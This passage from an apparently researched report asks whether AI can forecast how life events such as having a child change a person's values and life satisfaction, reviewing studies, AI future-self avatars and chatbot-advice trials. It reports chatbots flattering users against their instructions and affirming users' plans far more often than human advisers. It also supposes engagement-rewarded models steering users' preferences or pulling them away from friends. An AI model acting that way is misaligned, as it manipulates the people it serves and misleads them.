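A causal forest needs the same two assumptions as older adjustment methods. The first is that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the event happens as if at random. In the invented example, this is false because the survey didn't ask about the security of relationships, so a causal forest would attribute to motherhood a gain of 0.8 points that it didn't cause. Researchers can't test this assumption with the data, so they have to judge whether it is plausible. *United in Currency, Divided in Growth* (2026), a study of euro adoption, points out that the method can't create random variation where none exists.

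The second assumption is that every group of similar people includes some who experience the event and some who don't. If almost no women who are ambivalent about children have them, the data can't show how motherhood affects ambivalent women, no matter how large the panel is.

Panel data can also cause problems for an ordinary causal forest. According to *causalfe* (2026), which introduces software for this problem, the forest may split people by characteristics that merely reflect lasting differences between them. It can then estimate that an event affects two groups differently when it doesn't. To address this, the software removes these lasting differences within each group as it splits.

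Researchers can relax the first assumption if the event happens partly by chance. *A Non-parametric Direct Learning Approach to Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation* (2024) uses data on 478,005 American mothers from the 1980 census to study how a third child affects women's employment. Parents whose first two children are the same sex are more likely to have a third, and a child's sex is close to random. Comparing mothers whose first two children are the same sex with mothers who had a boy and a girl therefore works a little like an experiment. The sample is large enough to check whether the effect varies with women's age, income and education.

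This doesn't help with Anna's decision about a first child, and the census didn't measure life satisfaction. The IVF study did, and treatment success is partly random, but only 722 people in the study had undergone treatment. Separating broad groups in the army study took more than three times as many people. Linking the Danish treatment registers to a regular survey of life satisfaction might provide enough people to learn which women gain from having a child and which lose.

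## How much of one person's value change can be predicted

Researchers know much more about how the four life events change people's satisfaction than about how they change people's values. In the table below, the satisfaction figures for having a child and losing a partner come from Haehner and colleagues, who combined seven panels. The cancer figure comes from *Individuals' values over the lifecycle* (Petit, 2021), which used two long-running studies of British people born in 1958 and 1970. The other figures come from studies of a single event. SD stands for standard deviation.

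| Event | Average change in values | Average change in satisfaction | How long satisfaction stays changed | Spread between people | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having a child | Towards conservation after three months, size unclear | +0.16 SD in the first year | Mostly about two years | Unknown for values, wide for attitudes to working mothers | Fair for satisfaction, weak for values |
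| Disability or serious illness | Conservation +0.09 SD after cancer | −0.40 to −1.27 SD after disability, less after illness | Often many years, recovery disputed | Unknown for values; satisfaction varies with severity and personality | Fair for satisfaction, weak for values |
| Emigration | Two of ten values up by about 0.3 SD after 18 months | Life satisfaction up in one study, happiness down in another | At least three years | Unknown | Good for happiness, weak for values |
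| Losing a partner | Not measured | −0.47 SD in the first year | Most of the loss gone within four years | Unknown for values, SD of about 1 point in 10 for satisfaction | Fair for satisfaction, none for values |

The gaps in the spread column matter most to Anna, who wants to know about her own change and not the average.

Petit's figure for cancer is also indirect, because Petit inferred people's values from their opinions on authority, marriage, work, politics and inequality, including whether the death penalty is right for some crimes. People who had had cancer scored 0.088 standard deviations higher on conservation than others of the same sex and education who had the same score at the previous interview, 4 to 12 years earlier. Parents whose first child was a girl scored 0.032 higher than those whose first child was a boy. A child's sex is close to random, so this is good evidence that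 it caused the difference, but it doesn't show how having a child affects values, because everyone in the comparison had one.

### Averages from 35 studies

Pop and David pooled 35 studies and found an average effect of 0.328 standard deviations across all events and values. The results varied so much between studies that this average means little. I squared, the share of that variation that sampling error can't explain, was 97.7%. Pop and David consider this too high to speak of one overall effect, so they also report separate results for each event and broad group of values. This table shows three of the events.

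| Values | Passing time | Education | Emigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation | 0.456 | 0.322 | 0.222 |
| Openness to change | 0.362 | 0.225 | 0.205 |
| Self-enhancement | 0.284 | 0.285 | 0.203 |
| Self-transcendence | 0.372 | 0.312 | not reported |

"Passing time" covers studies that compared people's values at different times or ages without looking at a particular event. Its effect is larger than emigration's in all three groups where Pop and David report both. They warn that ordinary change over time may account for part of what looks like the effect of emigrating. The studies cover different lengths of time, so the comparison doesn't show that emigrating matters less than getting older.

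The direction of change is a bigger problem. Every effect in the table is positive, even though conservation and openness to change are opposites in Schwartz's theory. If researchers measure priorities by subtracting each person's average rating from each of their ratings, all four groups of values can't become more important at once. Perhaps many of the studies used raw ratings, which can all rise together. Or Pop and David may have pooled the size of each change and ignored its sign, which would fit their statement that they expected an effect in no particular direction. In that case, a rise of 0.3 in one study and a fall of 0.3 in another would average 0.3 instead of zero, and noise alone would produce a positive result.

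The figure for time also looks too large. At the pace Smallenbroek and Stanciu found in Dutch adults, about 0.02 standard deviations a year, a value would take more than 20 years to change by 0.456.

The largest effect Pop and David report is 0.936, for conservation values after war and terrorist attacks. They give its standard error as 5.847 and attribute the size of that error to small samples and mixed ages. But 5.847 is also the test statistic in the same row, so someone probably copied it into the wrong column. The confidence interval implies a standard error of 0.16. The mistake doesn't change the result, but it is a reason to treat the other figures with caution.

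Anna can't use this meta-analysis as a forecast, since it has no pooled result for births and no reliable direction for anything else.

### A benchmark from personality traits

Research on personality traits gives a better idea of how much change to expect, because Haehner and colleagues applied one method to ten events in all seven panels and compared each person only with themselves. The statistically significant changes averaged 0.05 standard deviations for traits and 0.13 for life satisfaction. These averages somewhat overstate the overall effect, because they include only the 17% of estimates that were significant.

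The largest significant change in a trait after a birth was in openness to experience, which fell by 0.09 standard deviations in the first year and 0.07 in the second. By the third year, the change was no longer significant. If values change the way traits do, Anna should expect a small average shift that may not last. But they may not, and nobody has done a comparable analysis of values.

Haehner and colleagues also calculated how much the events add to a prediction that already uses a person's usual level and age. On average, the events explained another 0.06% of the variance within people. The largest gain was 0.32%, for life satisfaction around the death of a partner. These figures are tiny partly because most people in each analysis never experienced the event. The model also applies the average path to everyone, and a model that could predict how individuals depart from that path might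 do much better.

Even average changes across thousands of people proved difficult to predict, and those should be much easier to forecast than Anna's. Before their analysis, Haehner and colleagues used an earlier meta-analysis of 44 studies to form 25 hypotheses about how traits, self-esteem and life satisfaction would change. Some were right, such as the prediction that openness would fall after marriage. Overall, though, the predicted directions had no significant relationship to the results.

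### Values that move together

Schwartz's circle offers a model some help. Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, tested whether people's values change in the pattern that the circle predicts. They questioned four groups twice:

- 811 school pupils in Germany and neighbouring countries, nine months apart
- 129 British students, a year apart
- 119 British students, three months apart
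- 135 Australian adults aged 18 to 67, two years apart

For each person, they subtracted the first score on each value from the second, then looked at which changes went together. In all four groups, the pattern resembled the circle. When one value became more important to someone, its neighbours tended to rise slightly and the opposing values tended to fall. There were exceptions. Among the students questioned three months apart, for example, changes in stimulation and hedonism went in opposite directions, although the two values are neighbours.

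A model could use this regularity to forecast two broad shifts instead of ten separate changes. One shift is between openness and conservation, and the other is between self-enhancement and self-transcendence. But those two dimensions explained only 33% to 36% of the variance in the changes, and the best two dimensions would have explained at least 20% even if the ten changes had been unrelated.

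Petit estimated that a rise in conservation lowers self-transcendence by about a third as much. Treating this as an effect of life events would be misleading, because the estimate is based mostly on differences in how conservative people already were at the previous interview. If anything, people who had had cancer scored slightly higher on self-transcendence, though this could be chance.

The circle also can't show which way Anna will move. The Australians reported which major events had happened to them between the two questionnaires, and each event was given points, from 20 for changing schools to 100 for the death of a spouse. People with more points changed their values more overall, with a correlation of 0.25, so event points explained about 6% of the variance in the amount of change. Tradition was the only single value for which points significantly predicted the amount of change,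 and even there they didn't predict the direction. Bardi, Lee and colleagues suggest that a shock may make some people more devout and lead others to give up their faith.

### How noise limits any forecast

Even a perfect understanding of Anna wouldn't allow a model to predict her questionnaire scores perfectly. Suppose a measure of security has a reliability of 0.75, meaning that 75% of the variance in scores comes from real differences between people and 25% is noise. Suppose also that scores before and after an event correlate at 0.60. (The numbers are illustrative but plausible. Bardi, Lee and colleagues cite a correlation of around 0.60 over two years, and the reliabilities they report for their own scales run from 0.47 to 0.81.)

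If the variance of the scores is 1 each time, the variance of the change is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.60, or 0.80. Noise contributes 0.25 at each interview, a total of 0.50, which leaves 0.30 for real change. The reliability of the change score is therefore

(0.75 + 0.75 − 1.20) / 0.80 = 0.375.

So even a model that perfectly predicted everyone's true change would explain only 37.5% of the variance in their measured change. Collecting more facts about people's lives or using a better algorithm can't raise this limit.

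A model can get around this by using regression to the mean to predict the noise. In this example, a rule that everyone moves 40% of the way back to the average explains 20% of the variance in measured change without using any information about anyone's life, but only 7.5% of the variance in real change. Researchers who claim that their model explains 20% of how people's values change should first show that it beats this rule.

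Suppose that having a child raises security by 0.2 standard deviations on average. Measured change has a standard deviation of about 0.89 (the square root of 0.80), so if change is normally distributed, about 59% of new parents would show a rise and 41% would show a fall or no change. Ninety per cent would be within about 1.47 standard deviations of the average, between −1.3 and +1.7. A model that explained 10% of the variance would reduce that margin only to 1.40.

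Anna's real change is a bit more predictable than her measured change. Its standard deviation would be about 0.55, so about 64% of parents would really come to value security more. The 90% range would run from −0.7 to +1.1, so Anna could still come to value security clearly less or far more.

Researchers could reduce the noise by giving people the same questionnaire three times over a few weeks and averaging the results. If the noise was independent each time, the average would have a reliability of 0.90. Doing this both before and after the event would raise the reliability of the change from 0.375 to 0.64. Existing panels measure change much less reliably. In the Dutch panel that Leijen and colleagues used, people's values correlated at 0.53 with their values one year later and at 0.44 with their values twelve years later. If all of the measured change in the first year was noise, only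 about 16% of the variance in measured change over the twelve years was real.

### Models that forecast survey answers

In *Beyond Static Snapshots*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026) used language models to forecast answers to the World Values Survey, which samples new people in each country every few years. They divided respondents by sex, age, education and income into 28 Chinese and 23 American groups, and took the most common answer in each group. The questions cover subjects such as trust, religion and politics, a broader range than Schwartz's ten values.

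The models learned how each group's answers had changed between the first two surveys, held in 2006 and 2011 in the United States and in 2007 and 2012 in China. They then used the second survey to predict the third, held in 2017 and 2018. Pi and colleagues also gave the models an analysis of three major events from the years in between that matched the subject of the question. On questions that appeared in all three surveys, the best versions scored about 82% in China and 80% in the United States, with partial credit for near misses on ten-point scales. With only a description of the group, the same models scored 60% and 54%.

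This improvement may not come from forecasting change. Pi and colleagues don't report the score for repeating each group's previous answer, which might also be high. The events happened after the second survey, so someone forecasting in 2011 couldn't have used them. The models had also learned from text written after 2018, which could include the survey's published results.

Some of the groups are also tiny. Pi and colleagues report that, among American groups, values changed most in young women with medium education and high incomes. Only 7 such women answered in 2011 and 18 in 2017, so the group's most common answer could easily have changed by chance.

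In one of their checks, a model without the extra training scored 67% in China when it received no events, 72% with three well-matched events, and 50% with three events chosen at random. The model changed its answers in response to irrelevant events, which is a risk for anyone who wants to tell a model about a life event and see how its answers change.

Even if the system were perfect, it would only give Anna the most common answer among people of her sex, age, education and income. Other researchers build digital twins, language models that use a person's interviews or earlier survey answers to answer as that person would. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes twins that Park and colleagues made in 2024 from interviews and surveys. The twins matched people's answers to an American social survey 86% as well as people matched their own answers when asked again.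 For example, if people repeat 80% of their answers, a twin with this score gets about 69% right.

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that a version given only demographic facts reached 74% on the same measure, so much of the accuracy didn't depend on knowing the person well. The tests also compared predictions with answers the researchers had hidden from the model, not with answers given years later. A twin could match all of Anna's answers at 31 and still fail to predict her answers at 36.

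Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, tested whether language models could predict people's later survey answers. Using the same Dutch panel as Leijen and colleagues, they gave the models answers from before 2023 and had them predict what 500 of those people said in 2023. With no personal information, GPT-5.4 chose the right answer 47.8% of the time. Facts such as age, income and household raised this to 50.7%, and earlier answers raised it to 53.1%. The best model reached 53.6%.

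The predictions covered many subjects, including health, work, politics and values. But the models' inputs came from one-off surveys and didn't include people's earlier answers to the questions being predicted, so the results don't show whether a model can predict better than assuming that people will give the same answers as before. Jia and colleagues also found that the models did worst on questions where people's answers vary widely and on people with unusual patterns of answers.

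Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, used an American panel from the COVID-19 pandemic to test whether digital twins respond to changing circumstances. Telling the models the date and what was happening at the time changed accuracy by half a percentage point or less for three of the four models. The models may have failed to use the information, or people's answers to these questions may not have depended much on the date.

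Zhang and Ma also found that twins reproduce a person's overall pattern of answers much better than they reproduce differences between people on a single question. In another dataset, most correlations on single questions were below 0.30. This is a serious weakness for forecasting value change, because a model has to predict which of two similar women will come to care more about security.

None of these studies predicted how one person's values would change after a birth, a disability, a move abroad or a bereavement. LifeSentence can't make this prediction either, because its data don't include values. Stronger models than the ones in these studies are now available and may do better, but they would still need a proper test.

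### Testing a forecast of changed values

Researchers could start with existing data from the Dutch panel, which has measured values repeatedly since 2008. Haehner and colleagues identified 818 people in it who had a child after their first personality questionnaire, and 271 who lost a partner. Researchers could give a model only each person's answers from before the event, then compare its predictions with the person's later answers. If most of the 818 parents answered the values questions both before and after the birth, the sample would probably be large enough to detect a model that explains just 1% of the variance in measured change. For the 271 bereaved people, a model would have to explain about 3% to be detected.

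Such a test is weak because researchers already have the answers. They can try many models and report the one that happens to work, and a model may have learned from published findings about the same panel. A convincing test would use forecasts that the team registers publicly before the events happen. In Grinza and colleagues' British sample, about 10% of childless people became parents within two years, so a team would need to recruit around 8,000 childless people to get 800 new parents in that time.

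Everyone would complete a values questionnaire several times at the start, and again one, three and five years after the event, with extra questions to detect response shift. The model would predict each person's values if they had a child and if they didn't, and give a 90% range for each prediction so that the researchers could check its calibration.

The researchers would then compare the model's errors with those of simpler forecasts. One is that the person's values won't change. A model could do better than this just by predicting the usual effects of ageing and the tendency of extreme scores to move back towards the average, so a second forecast should include both, along with the average change among similar people who had a child. A model with smaller errors than this second forecast is predicting some of the differences between individuals.

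The last comparison is with the person's own forecast. Before getting pregnant, Anna would predict her values at 36, and the researchers would later check whether the model's prediction was closer. People seem to underestimate how much they will change, but Anna knows things that no survey records, such as how she felt when she looked after her sister's baby for a week. If her forecast is as good as the model's, she has little reason to consult the model, unless combining the two works better than either alone.

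Even accurate predictions for parents wouldn't show that the model had correctly estimated the effect of having a child. To test predicted effects, researchers could use a ballot like New Zealand's for Tongan migrants. Before the draw, the model would predict how much moving would change each applicant's values. Afterwards, the researchers would compare winners with losers, separately for applicants with large and small predicted effects. If the model is right, the gap between winners and losers should be clearly wider in the group with large predicted effects.

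## AI-generated future selves and the risks of acting on forecasts

No model has yet passed a test like these, but people can already talk to AI-generated versions of their older selves. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how such conversations affect real decisions. They recruited 192 people in the United States, aged 18 to 28, who each named a choice between two options that they expected to face within a year and were unsure about. About 80% of the decisions concerned education, careers or moving. Only six concerned relationships or family, including one between law school and starting a family.

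The system built each avatar in four steps:

1. The participant answered questions about their life so far and about the work, family, finances and outlook they hoped to have in 30 years.
2. They uploaded a photo and a voice recording. Software aged and animated the face and cloned the voice.
3. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote "future memories", a first-person account by an older self who had taken one of the options.
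4. The avatar drew on these memories to answer the participant's questions aloud. The conversations lasted at least seven minutes.

The researchers designed the memories to show how each option could turn out well, in achievements, everyday feelings and sense of purpose. Someone choosing between law and medicine might therefore meet a fulfilled lawyer and a fulfilled doctor, but not a burnt-out version of either. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe the avatars as simulations whose accuracy can't be guaranteed.

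The avatars don't forecast how values change either, because the model builds the older self from the young person's current hopes. If Anna prizes adventure at 31, her avatar would probably describe an adventurous life at 61, even though people tend to care less about stimulation as they age.

### What the avatars changed

The researchers randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of four avatar groups. One group met an avatar for option A, another met an avatar for option B, and a third met both. The fourth group met both as well as an avatar for option C, which the system had generated. For example, a person torn between medicine and engineering who had mentioned a love of teaching might meet a professor of bioengineering.

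| Avatars met | Change measured | Avatar group | Controls | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Switched to A | 18.4% | 8.1% | 0.068 |
| B only | Switched to B | 15.4% | 5.3% | 0.054 |
| A and B | Switched to A or B | 34.2% | 10.8% | 0.015 |
| A, B and C | Chose an option other than A or B | 20.0% | 2.7% | 0.019 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the avatars had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The results for the single avatars miss this threshold, although the abstract calls their effects significant. In a separate regression, people who met only avatar B were more likely than controls to change their minds (p = 0.028), but this analysis counted switches in any direction.

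The groups were small, with 37 to 40 people each. After meeting two avatars, 13 of 38 people switched, compared with 4 of 37 controls, and 8 of 40 people chose option C. The published p-values for these two results match a one-sided test, which tests for a difference only in the expected direction. A two-sided test gives about 0.03 for each, so both are still significant at the 0.05 level. For the single avatars, it gives about 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B. The B figure assumes that 2.7% of controls switched to B. That percentage appears elsewhere in the paper and fits the control group's total better than the 5.3% in the table.

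The talking faces may have contributed little even to the two clearer results. Controls thought about their decision in their usual way and clicked a button when they were ready, so they may have spent much less time on it. They also had to come up with a third option themselves. A written suggestion of option C might have worked just as well, without requiring people to share their face and voice.

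The groups didn't differ significantly in how much their decisional conflict or sense of agency changed. All groups, including the controls, felt more connected to their future selves afterwards. Nobody checked whether people acted on their new choices, and those who switched reported weaker intentions to follow through. The trial shows that an attractive story about the future can change what people say they will do, but it gives no evidence that they chose better.

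### Whether AI advice leaves people better off

Longer trials have followed people after ordinary conversations with chatbots. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in Britain to spend 20 minutes talking with GPT-4o about either their hobbies or a personal issue involving health, careers or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. People seemed as willing to follow high-stakes advice as trivial advice.

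At the follow-up, people who received personal advice scored no better on a combined measure of mood, mental health and well-being than those who chatted about hobbies. They felt slightly worse straight after the conversation. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that people felt happier just after discussing emotional topics with a chatbot than after writing about the same topics in a journal, so the immediate effect may depend on the activity used for comparison.

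People can also say they followed advice without having been changed by it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Those who consulted a chatbot chose to give £25.80 on average, those who consulted another person £28.30, and those who had no advice £30.40. These differences could be due to chance, even though participants rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers.

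The chatbot may have had little influence because it adapted to the people it was advising. When the researchers asked the same model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations where it suggested a donation, the average suggestion was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers'. It also affirmed people's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. A chatbot explaining a forecast to Anna might likewise soften whatever she seemed not to want to hear.

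Two trials compared chatbots with written exercises, which cost almost nothing. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) reports one of them, in which employed adults set three career goals. Two weeks later, people who had talked to an AI coach rated their progress at 3.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.02 for people who had received no help. People who had answered a written questionnaire rated theirs at 3.34, not significantly different from the coached group. The coach made people feel more accountable, but it didn't lead them to choose goals they had stronger personal reasons to pursue.

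The other trial, by Soh and colleagues, had people reflect on their careers for four days, either with a GPT-4o chatbot or by answering nearly identical questions in a survey. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the larger of its two studies, participants in the chatbot group ended slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful. These participants also reported a weaker sense of purpose and meaning, but were more flexible about their careers. More doubt isn't necessarily bad, since some of these people may have been about to commit to the wrong career.

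Nepal and colleagues then analysed the conversations. The chatbot was instructed not to flatter people and to challenge them gently, but it praised them in half of its turns and almost never challenged them. The people it pressed most often to make a decision ended up the most doubtful. The pressing may have caused the doubt, but the chatbot also asked again when people hesitated, so it may simply have pressed doubtful people more often.

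Some of the models used in these trials are now well behind the best, and no trial followed anyone through a birth, a disability, a move abroad or a bereavement. The trials do suggest that Anna should try writing down her own answers before she pays for an avatar. They also suggest that her trust in a chatbot and her willingness to follow its advice are not good evidence that it will help.

### Forecasts that make themselves true or false

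Suppose Anna and her partner read a model's forecast that they have a 70% chance of separating if they have a child. They might treat separation as inevitable and stop making an effort, which would make it more likely. Or they might respond to the warning by agreeing in advance how to divide the night feeds, and stay together as a result. Researchers call it performative prediction when a forecast changes the outcome it predicts.

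Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces this idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast can make it wrong. Sometimes that is the aim. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting a medical condition so that it can be prevented. Similarly, if a model predicts that Ruth is likely to suffer prolonged grief and a nurse's calls help her recover, the forecast has served its purpose even though the prolonged grief never occurs.

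*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) shows in an experiment that people can change their behaviour just because they believe an AI has predicted it. Participants could take two boxes or only the second. The first always held $1. The second held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The contents were fixed before participants chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more.

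Between 41% and 45% of people gave up the certain dollar when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, though no AI had. When a random process filled the second box, only 15% to 26% gave it up. In a five-round version, the supposed AI made the same prediction for a given person every round, but its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people's choices shifted.

Some of that rise is probably ordinary learning. People whose AI always predicted that they would take both boxes kept finding the second box empty, which is a good reason to take the first one as well. Predictions by human experts also changed people's choices in hypothetical scenarios such as job interviews, and did so somewhat more than predictions by an AI. The experiment is good evidence that a prediction can influence small choices, but nobody has shown that a forecast changes how satisfied someone becomes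 as a parent or what they value.

Performative prediction also makes it harder to define a good forecast. In an extreme case, couples would believe whatever a model predicted, and their chance of staying together would become exactly the predicted chance. If the model gave 100 couples a 50% chance, about 50 would stay together. The forecast would be perfectly calibrated but explain none of the variance, because it wouldn't distinguish the couples who last from those who don't. A forecast of 100% would lead every couple to stay together, and a forecast of 0% would lead every couple to separate. Both would be perfectly accurate, so the company couldn't use accuracy to choose between them.

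Perdomo proves that forecasters can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, even when the predictions influence the outcomes. But he also shows that such predictions can be as uninformative as the 50% forecast in this example.

Separate forecasts for each choice remove part of the problem. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) uses Covid-19 as an example. A forecast of many infections may lead a government to impose social distancing, which then makes the forecast wrong. A forecaster can instead predict many infections without distancing and few with it, and both predictions can be right whatever the government does. The two forecasts Anna needs, with a child and without one, work the same way. But they would still affect the outcome if hearing that motherhood would make her unhappy led her to notice every bad day.

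### Mistakes that stay hidden

If many people reject an option because of a forecast, a mistake in the forecast can go unnoticed for years, because none of them will find out what they missed.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the mechanism with a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy only to the patients likely to live longest. The centre uses a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is withholding it from the patients it would help most.

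As an invented example, suppose that 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing ones survived for six months when everyone received treatment. Under the new policy, the figures are 60% and 20%. The model predicted that the second group would do worse, and now it separates the groups even better than before. A calibration check would reveal a problem, because the model predicted 40% survival for the second group and only 20% survived. But if the hospital retrains the model on the new patients, it will correctly predict 20%.

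van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in the setting they study, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it hasn't changed patients' outcomes, so it was no use for deciding on treatment. A hospital therefore has to ask whether patients are doing better, as well as whether the predictions are correct. Their cancer example is hypothetical, although their simulations suggest that such harm wouldn't require unusual conditions.

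The same thing could happen with life choices. Imagine that a model wrongly predicts that women who are ambivalent about having children would lose a full point of life satisfaction by having one. Of 1,000 ambivalent women who consult it, 900 stay childless and rate their lives at 7.2, as the model predicted for childless women. The other 100 have children anyway and are happy. They were probably the least ambivalent of the group, so the company could dismiss them as exceptions. The next version of the model would be trained on data from even fewer ambivalent mothers.

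This risk is still conjecture, because no widely used service makes such forecasts and tracks the results. A company could guard against it by randomly assigning users to get the forecast immediately or after a delay, then comparing how the two groups fare. That would show whether the forecast helps people on average, but not whether any one woman chose correctly. The company should also report results separately for different groups, because language models estimate satisfaction less accurately in poorer countries.

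### Steering people towards preferences that are easy to satisfy

A system built to satisfy its users can succeed by improving their lives or by changing what they want. Suppose a company judges its model by the share of users who rate their lives at 7 or above five years later. Among people like Anna's brother, half of those who emigrate rate their lives at 9 and half at 5, while everyone who stays gives a 7. Staying meets the target every time and emigrating only half the time, so the model recommends staying to all of them. The average rating is 7 either way, and some of these people would happily have taken the risk.

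The model could also do better on this measure by lowering people's expectations. An avatar that spoke fondly of a quiet life might persuade someone to stop wanting a difficult career, and that person might honestly report being satisfied. People raise the same worry about adapted preferences in the debate over disability, but here a company would profit from the adaptation. In the Center for Humane Technology's podcast interview *Do You Want To Become A Vampire?* (2021), L. A. Paul asks whether to count the preferences people had before using a technology or the ones it gave them.

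Some evidence suggests that using AI changes people's preferences, though not their personal values. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, followed 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues with rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. People could choose both. The researchers randomly assigned the conversation topics. The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people assigned to personal conversations and fell by 1.2 points among those assigned to impersonal ones, so the personal conversations probably caused the shift.

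The more often ChatGPT validated someone's feelings or expressed empathy, the more likely that person was to choose AI at the end. The chatbot's behaviour wasn't randomly assigned, so people who were already warming to it may have prompted more sympathetic replies. But if a company rewarded a model for bringing users back, the model could learn to give more of these replies without anyone intending to turn people away from their friends.

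Personal data may matter less to this process than repeated use. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for five days. Several changes in how people saw and used the AI came mainly from repeated conversations, whether or not the chatbot knew anything about them, though personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information. The paper also cites earlier work suggesting that recommender systems can shape what users want as well as respond to it.

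Steering could also be deliberate. Poonsiriwong and colleagues imagine a careers app that has deals with certain employers and generates its most vivid future selves for jobs at those employers, so users would hear the sales pitch in their own voice. Such an app is plausible, but there is only weak evidence that a single avatar can push people towards the option it represents, and nobody has shown that an avatar can make people's values easier to satisfy.

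### Employers, insurers and governments

Organisations have already tried to predict some of these events. In 2016, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Castlight Health, which managed health benefits for American employers, was looking for women who might soon become pregnant. It used their ages, their searches in its app and insurance claims showing who had stopped filling birth-control prescriptions. Castlight sent the women health advice and gave employers only group totals. But a manager who wanted to avoid paying for maternity leave could use the same predictions if they were linked to names.

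In 2018, the governor of Salta, a province in Argentina, said a system developed with Microsoft could predict five or six years in advance which girls were likely to become pregnant as teenagers. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires found that its builders had tested it on near-copies of its training records, which made it look more accurate than it was. American health insurers have bought data on people's purchases and family circumstances to predict their medical costs, though the insurers said they didn't use it to set prices.

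As with warnings of prolonged grief, even a fairly good model could be wrong about most of the women it flagged. An employer who quietly passed over all of these women would harm every one of them, and most would not know why.

Insurers and governments could also misuse forecasts of adaptation. Agreeable people seem to recover more of their life satisfaction after becoming disabled, so an insurer might offer an agreeable person less compensation for the same injury. A government might cut support for disabled people because a model predicts that they will adapt. Either decision would wrongly treat satisfaction as the only thing people care about. There seems to be no documented case of either.

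American law protects people better against predictions of pregnancy than against predictions of illness. Employers may not discriminate against women because they are pregnant, and in 1991 the Supreme Court applied this protection to women who might become pregnant. The Americans with Disabilities Act protects people who have a disability or whose employer believes they have one, but two federal appeals courts ruled in 2019 that it doesn't protect someone whose employer only expects them to become disabled. A 2008 law bars employers and health insurers from discriminating based on genetic information, but it doesn't cover life or disability insurance.

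EU data protection law restricts the use of health data and limits important decisions made by software alone. The EU's AI Act classifies systems as high-risk if they are used for hiring, pricing life and health insurance, or deciding who gets public benefits. High-risk systems must have documentation and human oversight. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these requirements from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

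The AI Act also bans manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. This ban could cover a careers app that secretly promoted its partners' jobs. It would be harder to apply to a system that had made its users easier to please, because they might sincerely deny that the system had harmed them.

Neither the EU nor the United States has rules specifically for life forecasts that people request for themselves. Consumer law generally forbids companies to lie about how accurate their products are. But a company that describes its avatar as an aid to the imagination isn't claiming that it is accurate, and the avatar may still change someone's mind.

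### Exposing intimate data

The system in the future-self trial built its avatars from a person's face, voice, life story, hopes and an important decision they hadn't yet made. It used AI tools from Google, ElevenLabs and Anthropic. Anyone running a service that forecast Anna's life after a birth would also want to know about her health, her income and how secure her relationship is. Much of that information concerns her partner, who may not have agreed to share it.

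Leaks and misuse of similar data are well documented. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission settled with Flo, a period-tracking app, over allegations that it had shared information about users' periods and pregnancies with companies including Facebook and Google after promising to keep it private. A hacker stole psychotherapy records from Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of clinics, and in 2020 demanded money from individual patients to keep their records secret.

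A forecast adds new information that can be just as damaging. If a model estimates that Anna has a 60% chance of separating, her partner could find the prediction in her account, and a lawyer might ask for it in a custody dispute. The lawyer's request is conjecture, but such a forecast isn't automatically confidential. The main American health privacy law applies to doctors, hospitals and insurers but not to most apps. A 2023 Washington State law goes further and covers health information that companies infer from other data. European law strongly protects data that reveals someone's health, but it is less clear how this applies to a guess about an illness the person doesn't yet have.

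Anna could avoid some of this exposure by running a model with downloadable weights on her own computer, so that her answers never leave it. She could also use published averages for people like her, without sharing any information about herself. She wouldn't lose much accuracy, because the models can currently add little about her as an individual.

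## Whether an accurate forecast would settle a transformative choice

Suppose models could accurately forecast Anna's values and life satisfaction at 36, both with and without a child. On L. A. Paul's account of transformative choice, she might still not know what to do, because she can't know what having a child is like until she has one, and having one may change the preferences by which she judges it.

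### The vampire and the first child

Paul opens her 2014 book on the subject with *Becoming a Vampire*, a chapter that imagines someone being offered a painless bite that would make her immortal, strong and glamorous. In return, she would have to drink blood and avoid sunlight. All her friends have already accepted and love their new lives. They urge her to join them, but say a human can't understand what it's like. If she refuses, she will never get another chance.

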